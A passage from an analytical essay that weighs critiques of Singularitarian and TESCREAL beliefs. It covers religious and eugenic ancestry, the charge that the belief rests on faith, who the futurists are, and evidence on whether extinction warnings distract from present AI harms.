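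In a comment under Doctorow's column, the Australian writer Damien Broderick objected that the Singularity is a metaphor drawn from an exponential graph, not a religious vision, and that "Nobody expects Jesus Christ to be there." He was right that its proposed cause differs from a religious one. Yudkowsky had made the same point in his principle of Ultratechnology, which requires a technological cause. But Broderick also mentioned that frozen people might one day return to life, which still resembles a religious hope.

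### Ancestry and the fear of death

The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn grew up in an evangelical family, studied at a Bible college and lost her faith, then became absorbed in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. She later recognised in it many of the promises she had given up. She traces the word "transhuman" to an 1814 English translation of Dante's *Paradiso*. Dante had coined a verb for passing beyond the human on his way to heaven. She also cites the parallels with Teilhard as evidence.

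Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who left evangelical Christianity and became a transhumanist, has a similar history. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres says that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". These two cases show that such ideas can replace a lost faith, but it would take a survey to show how often they do. Kurzweil seems to enjoy the comparison to religion. Fisher and Severini note that he answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

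An idea isn't false because it has religious origins. Georges Lemaître, who proposed what became the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. Astronomers accepted the theory because the evidence supported it.

The science journalist Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, puts more weight on the fear of death. He debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit and at the time regarded the movement as a harmless cult for people "too smart to worship God", who worshipped technology instead because it might let them live forever. Kurzweil's views and actions give this reading much support. He rejects the idea that death gives life meaning, and he has kept boxes of his late father's papers in the hope that an AI could use them to recreate him.

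If wishful thinking produced the forecasts, forecasters should tend to expect the Singularity just in time to save them from death. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, thought she saw this pattern among colleagues who expected to upload their minds. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for it in a collection of AI forecasts in 2012 and found no sign of it. More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI about 15 to 25 years after their predictions. A wish to live forever also can't easily explain why MIRI's leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone.

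Motives matter when we rely on someone's judgment instead of checking the argument. Suppose an expert with nothing at stake has an 80% chance of believing in a coming Singularity if it really is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Learning that she believes in it multiplies the odds that it is coming by four. If an expert who longs to escape death has a 90% chance of believing in the first case and 60% in the second, learning that he believes in it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. His opinion is therefore weaker evidence than hers, but his motives don't affect whether a calculation he shows us is correct.

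### Whether the belief rests on faith

The most careful case for the charge of faith is that of Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. They apply a framework from the philosophy of religion for beliefs about things that are very important and that nobody has seen. Their argument has five steps:

1. The claim that a Singularity will come within, say, a century is a belief of this kind.
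2. Such a belief can rest on argument (rationalism), on direct perception (empiricism), or on neither (fideism).
3. The arguments for a coming Singularity fail.
4. Nobody has perceived a Singularity, and what people can perceive counts against one, since a bright toddler is far better at conversation than any computer.
5. Believers are therefore fideists, who believe without evidence or even against it.

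The word "fideism" is contentious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems to have entered philosophy in the late nineteenth century as a name for a Catholic movement that stressed tradition over reason. Bringsjord and Bringsjord accept that some serious religious thinkers, such as Kierkegaard, have defended fideistic belief, but they don't think it belongs in science or engineering. They don't conclude that the Singularity won't happen. A belief held without good reason can still be true, as when someone guesses the winning lottery number.

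For the third step, Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors attacked the philosopher David Chalmers's version of Good's argument, which starts from the premise that people will eventually build human-level AI unless something prevents it. They asked readers to suppose that human minds can do things no ordinary computer can, such as completing infinitely many steps. If AI and the process of building it are both limited to ordinary computation, AI will never match humans. Nobody can rule this out by logic alone, so the premise isn't certain.

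This shows very little, because a premise can be uncertain and still be 90% likely. Michael Anissimov, who then worked for the Singularity Institute, replied that decades of cognitive science gave no reason to think brains have such powers. The framework does allow weaker kinds of rationalism, which don't demand proof. But if a probable argument is enough to escape the charge of faith, the critics also have to show that the arguments for a Singularity are improbable.

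The three categories need to leave room for probability, as earthquake forecasting shows. Seismologists expect a large earthquake in California within the next century. They can't prove that it will happen, and they can't yet feel it, but nobody would call them fideists, because they have measured the strain on the faults.

The fourth step has become less convincing. Computers can now hold conversations far beyond any toddler's ability. The critics also proposed testing whether a computer could write a program from the mathematical description of a simple function. Vinge answered that this sounded possible with the software of 2012, and AI now writes much harder programs every day. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, but the observable evidence now favors the believers.

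Vinge also conceded in his reply that pure argument was almost useless outside mathematics and that well-designed experiments were rarely possible for questions about future technology, which is why he preferred to plan with scenarios. He wrote that some of the people involved might be "somewhat fideistic", but that this was fine because without such entrepreneurs the world would have fewer failures and also fewer inventions. This defends faith as a motive for trying something, but it gives nobody else a reason to expect success.

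Believers often answer the whole religious charge by saying that neither the origin of an idea nor the motive for holding it can refute an argument. This answers the criticisms that their belief descends from religion and that it is motivated by fear of death. It doesn't answer the criticism that the belief rests on faith, because the critic is saying that believers have no adequate argument. They can answer that only by producing one and letting others examine it.

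Some singularitarian beliefs have better support than others. METR's measurements are evidence for rapid progress in AI over the next few years. Nothing comparable supports Kurzweil's sixth epoch, in which intelligence fills the universe. The claim that AI will improve itself until it is far beyond humans falls between these two, and Thorstad considers it poorly supported. But a person who overrates an argument can change her mind when someone points out the mistake. Yudkowsky changed his several times, even though this considerably disrupted his own plans. People who believe on faith alone don't usually do that.

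### Who the futurists are

The political charge has three parts: the worldview serves a narrow group, diverts attention from present harms, and excuses concentrated power. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who had written a book about the damage done by algorithms, made much of this case in "Know Thy Futurist", an October 2017 essay for Boston Review. She classified futurists by whether they believe in a singularity and whether they worry about the future:

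| | Expects a singularity | Doesn't focus on one |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | Kurzweil, investors in life extension, builders of floating cities outside any state | Paid speakers and corporate futurists who promote new technology |
| Worried | Yudkowsky, effective altruists and, less neatly, Elon Musk | O'Neil and other critics of present-day algorithms |

O'Neil described the hopeful believers as mostly rich white men who had never been oppressed. She thought this gave them an "I win" blind spot, the assumption that a system that works for them must be good. She found the worried believers more sympathetic but "woefully simplistic" about current problems. Her own group, mostly women, gay men and people of colour, worried about personality tests that reject qualified applicants and risk scores that lead judges to pass longer sentences.

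The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He mainly objected that O'Neil described the believers' wealth, race and sex but never asked whether a singularity would happen. He also thought it odd to treat better medicine as a hobby of privileged men, since sick people of every kind want it.

Alexander was right that the accuracy of a prediction doesn't depend on who makes it. If a poor woman and a billionaire both forecast AGI by 2030, they will both be right or both be wrong. He was also right to reject O'Neil's claim that the average person would see no difference between a singularity and today's unfair algorithms. People might not survive a singularity, whereas someone denied a loan by an algorithm is still alive and can complain.

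But O'Neil was also asking whose vision of the future people should fight for, and the make-up of the group matters to that question. A committee of motorists may forecast traffic on a new road accurately and still forget the pavement. Alexander's summary, that the worried sceptics must be right because of who they are, made her argument look weaker than it was. She had supported their worries with examples of harm and called her own classification unscientific.

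They also disagreed about whether the groups were enemies. Alexander compared them to climate scientists who study next year's hurricanes and those who study sea levels a century from now. He pointed to a 2017 conference at Asilomar whose organisers cared mainly about superintelligence but also invited leading experts on algorithmic bias. The resulting principles covered both subjects. The example shows that the two groups could cooperate, but not how they would divide a limited budget.

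### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have made the best-known version of the political charge. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL, and they published their full argument the next year. The letters stand for seven overlapping ideologies, three of which are transhumanism, Extropianism and Singularitarianism. The other four are:

- Cosmism, which in its modern form expects people to merge with technology and spread through the universe.
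- Rationalism, the movement around the forum LessWrong that tries to improve people's reasoning.
- Effective altruism, which uses evidence to work out how to do the most good.
- Longtermism, which treats improving the very long-run future as a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI and have their roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling heredity. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, says they drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reports about money and organisations, and histories of eugenics. Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. Eugenicists in the first wave tried to change who had children, which would take generations to have an effect. Proponents of the second hope to use genetic engineering and other technologies to change people within one generation.

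The historical link is Teilhard's friend Julian Huxley, a leading British eugenicist who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation with Torres, Gebru said she had expected a subtle connection and was surprised to find a direct one. She mentioned Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI and hoped to create minds beyond the human. Torres's main example was Bostrom, who took part in the Extropian movement, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

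There is good evidence that these communities overlap. The descent from Huxley is less direct, since Globaia, which presents the thesis to a general audience, dates the modern transhumanist movement to the late 1980s, some thirty years after Huxley promoted the word "transhumanism". Eugenic origins don't refute an idea any more than religious origins do. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers who study racial bias in algorithms routinely use.

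Transhumanists usually answer that they want to let individuals choose, whereas the old eugenicists wanted to coerce them. Torres doubts that this difference would last. If most parents paid to make their children more intelligent, the rest might feel they had no real choice. This is a serious worry about enhancement, but it applies less directly to building an AGI, which changes nobody's genes.

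A closer connection is the belief that intelligence is one measurable quantity and that more of it is always better. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres trace the movement's interest in IQ back to the first eugenicists. If intelligence isn't a single quantity, some talk of machines rising above humans on a single scale makes little sense. But an AI could still become powerful by outperforming people at chemistry, strategy and persuasion separately.

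Gebru and Torres also argue that the old prejudices survive. They object that several leading figures have cited Charles Murray, notorious for his claims about race and IQ. Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a racist email he sent to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. Torres also cites Peter Singer's defence of killing some severely disabled newborns, but Singer reached that view through arguments in medical ethics that have nothing to do with AGI. Such evidence is relevant to whether anyone should trust these people to decide what AGI is for, but it can't show whether AGI is possible.

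Part of Gebru and Torres's thesis does not depend on history. They say that an AGI is inherently unsafe because it has no defined purpose. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for particular tasks instead. Yudkowsky could agree with much of this, although he is among the people they criticise.

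### One faith or several

Critics of the thesis say that it groups together people who disagree about almost everything that matters. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, contrasts Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite halt to AI research, with Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cost lives. Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community, accepts that the two share assumptions that would surprise an outsider, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But Brennan thinks Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as though they held them all. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met an adherent of cosmism, one of the seven.

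Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies AI, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out many other strands of AI's history. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and compared the disputes to quarrels within a family. In Torres's view, those who want to stop AI development and those who want to speed it up disagree about the danger and the timing, but both hope that humanity's descendants will eventually fill space.

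The two groups do share a hope, but it can't explain why one wants governments to ban the technology that the other is racing to build. To explain that, we need to know how dangerous each group thinks AI is and what each stands to gain. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres acknowledges that Microsoft and Google want profits and calls the ideology the other, equally important part of the explanation. The ideology helps explain why some founders chose AGI as a goal long before it made money. It explains less about why so many companies pursue AGI now, and almost nothing about why the Chinese government supports AI.

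Members of the supposed family also make the religious charge against each other. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and the suspect had written about his fear that AI would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky condemned violence and said that only law could prevent extinction. Andreessen, whom Torres would describe as a member of the same faith, nevertheless blamed an "apocalypse cult" for radicalising its followers.

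Torres went further in the Religion News Service interview, published in May, arguing that even the best outcome of the race would leave humans sidelined and eventually eliminated. Brennan answered that Yudkowsky is one of the most "anti-death" people they have ever met. The dispute is partly about identity, a question that no measurement of AI progress will settle. If a woman copies her mind into a computer and her body dies, Yudkowsky may say that she has survived, while Torres would say that a machine has replaced her.

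### Whose paradise and whose power

The journalist Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, attacked the vision itself in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Horgan says the book examines whether superintelligence, immortality and the colonisation of space are possible, and whether they are desirable. In a talk about the book, Becker showed Jeff Bezos arguing that people will have to limit their numbers and energy use unless they move into space.

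Settling space would postpone that limit for less time than Bezos's argument suggests. If people used 3% more energy every year, their consumption would grow a millionfold in about 470 years. A million extra planets, each with as much energy as Earth can supply, would delay the limit by less than five centuries. Settling space may still be worthwhile, but it can't make endless exponential growth possible.

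Another of Becker's clips shows Altman saying that climate change will not be very hard to deal with once there is a powerful superintelligence. Horgan objects that the data centres needed to build one are making the problem worse. Altman may be right, but even someone who gives him a 50% chance should keep cutting emissions in case he is wrong, rather than use the hope of superintelligence as an excuse to delay.

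Thelot asks who would get into the promised paradise. The best-known visionaries are mostly Western men, and uploading a mind or leaving the planet would probably be very expensive. Facial recognition already misidentifies dark-skinned people more often than others. *Whose Safety? (2026)* raises the same question about AI safety, and argues that the "humanity" its supporters hope to save has often left out Black people. Yudkowsky's globalism required a Singularity for everyone, but that principle doesn't provide the money for anyone's treatment. This worry is about who would benefit from AI, so it doesn't weaken the warnings of extinction, which would kill everyone.

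*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, says that companies use the language of safety and of "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. If AGI could save or destroy everyone and will arrive anyway, the people who consider themselves most responsible can claim a duty to build it first, and can then present ordinary restrictions on their business as a danger to humanity. The rhetorician Carrico similarly complains that futurists recast political struggles over technology as destiny. Belief in that destiny can also help start a race to build AGI.

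But the same beliefs can support limits on power. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, notes that longtermism can be used to justify the pursuit of AGI or to criticise it. MIRI's proposed halt would take power from every AI company but give a great deal to the governments of the United States and China.

Some defences of rapid progress do not depend on the distant future. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that longtermist ethics serve to justify sacrifices today for a better tomorrow, and cites as an example Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is "a form of murder". But Andreessen was talking about deaths from car crashes and pandemics, which kill people now, so his argument does not depend on how much anyone values the distant future.

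### Testing the charge of distraction

O'Neil, Gebru, Torres and Thelot say that speculation about the future distracts from harms that AI already causes. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes a sharper version of this criticism, in which elites worry about extinction because it is one of the few AI disasters that would also affect them. This may explain why some people care about extinction, but whether their concern distracts others is a separate question that researchers can test.

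Warnings about distant risks distract from present harms if present harms get less attention than they would have without the warnings. A rise in the share of attention given to distant risks does not prove this. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles a month about AI, 80 of them about present harms. After a famous warning of extinction, they publish 300, of which 150 are about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the number has almost doubled. To show distraction, a researcher has to estimate how much attention present harms would have received without the warning.

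In a 2025 study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. They showed such warnings to some of their more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain and not to others. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence against distraction among ordinary readers. It is weak evidence about legislators, whose time for hearings is limited, or foundations with fixed budgets.

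Whether a donation diverts money from work on AI's present harms depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. If a donor gives $100 million to research on superintelligence and would otherwise have given $10 million of it to work on biased algorithms, the donation diverts $10 million. Jed McCaleb, who founded a Bitcoin exchange, gave MIRI $500,000, but nobody knows whether he would have given any of it to critics of algorithms. Brennan points out that large effective altruist funders support causes that help people now as well as those that protect future people. But much of the money for helping people now goes to global health, so it doesn't show that work on AI's present harms has lost no funding.

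Researchers' careers would provide similar evidence. The charge would gain support if many people had left the study of algorithmic bias to work on superintelligence, but Paul Christiano and Scott Aaronson came from quantum computing. Gebru told Torres in the Truthdig conversation that people with these beliefs now control so much of the money and direction of AI that they are "preventing me from doing my job". A fair count of the losses would also have to include people like her, who stay in their field but find it harder to get support.

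The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses both kinds of risk. It bans some present uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Distraction could still have weakened the rules on present harms. To find out, someone would have to compare successive drafts and ask the people who negotiated them.

Companies might also talk about distant risks as a deliberate diversion. In May 2023 Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction, and the next month Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk. The lobbying had begun in 2022, before the warning, so although this looks like hypocrisy, it doesn't show that the warning made the lobbying succeed. Internal messages in which executives planned to talk about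 extinction to avoid rules on bias or privacy would be much stronger evidence.
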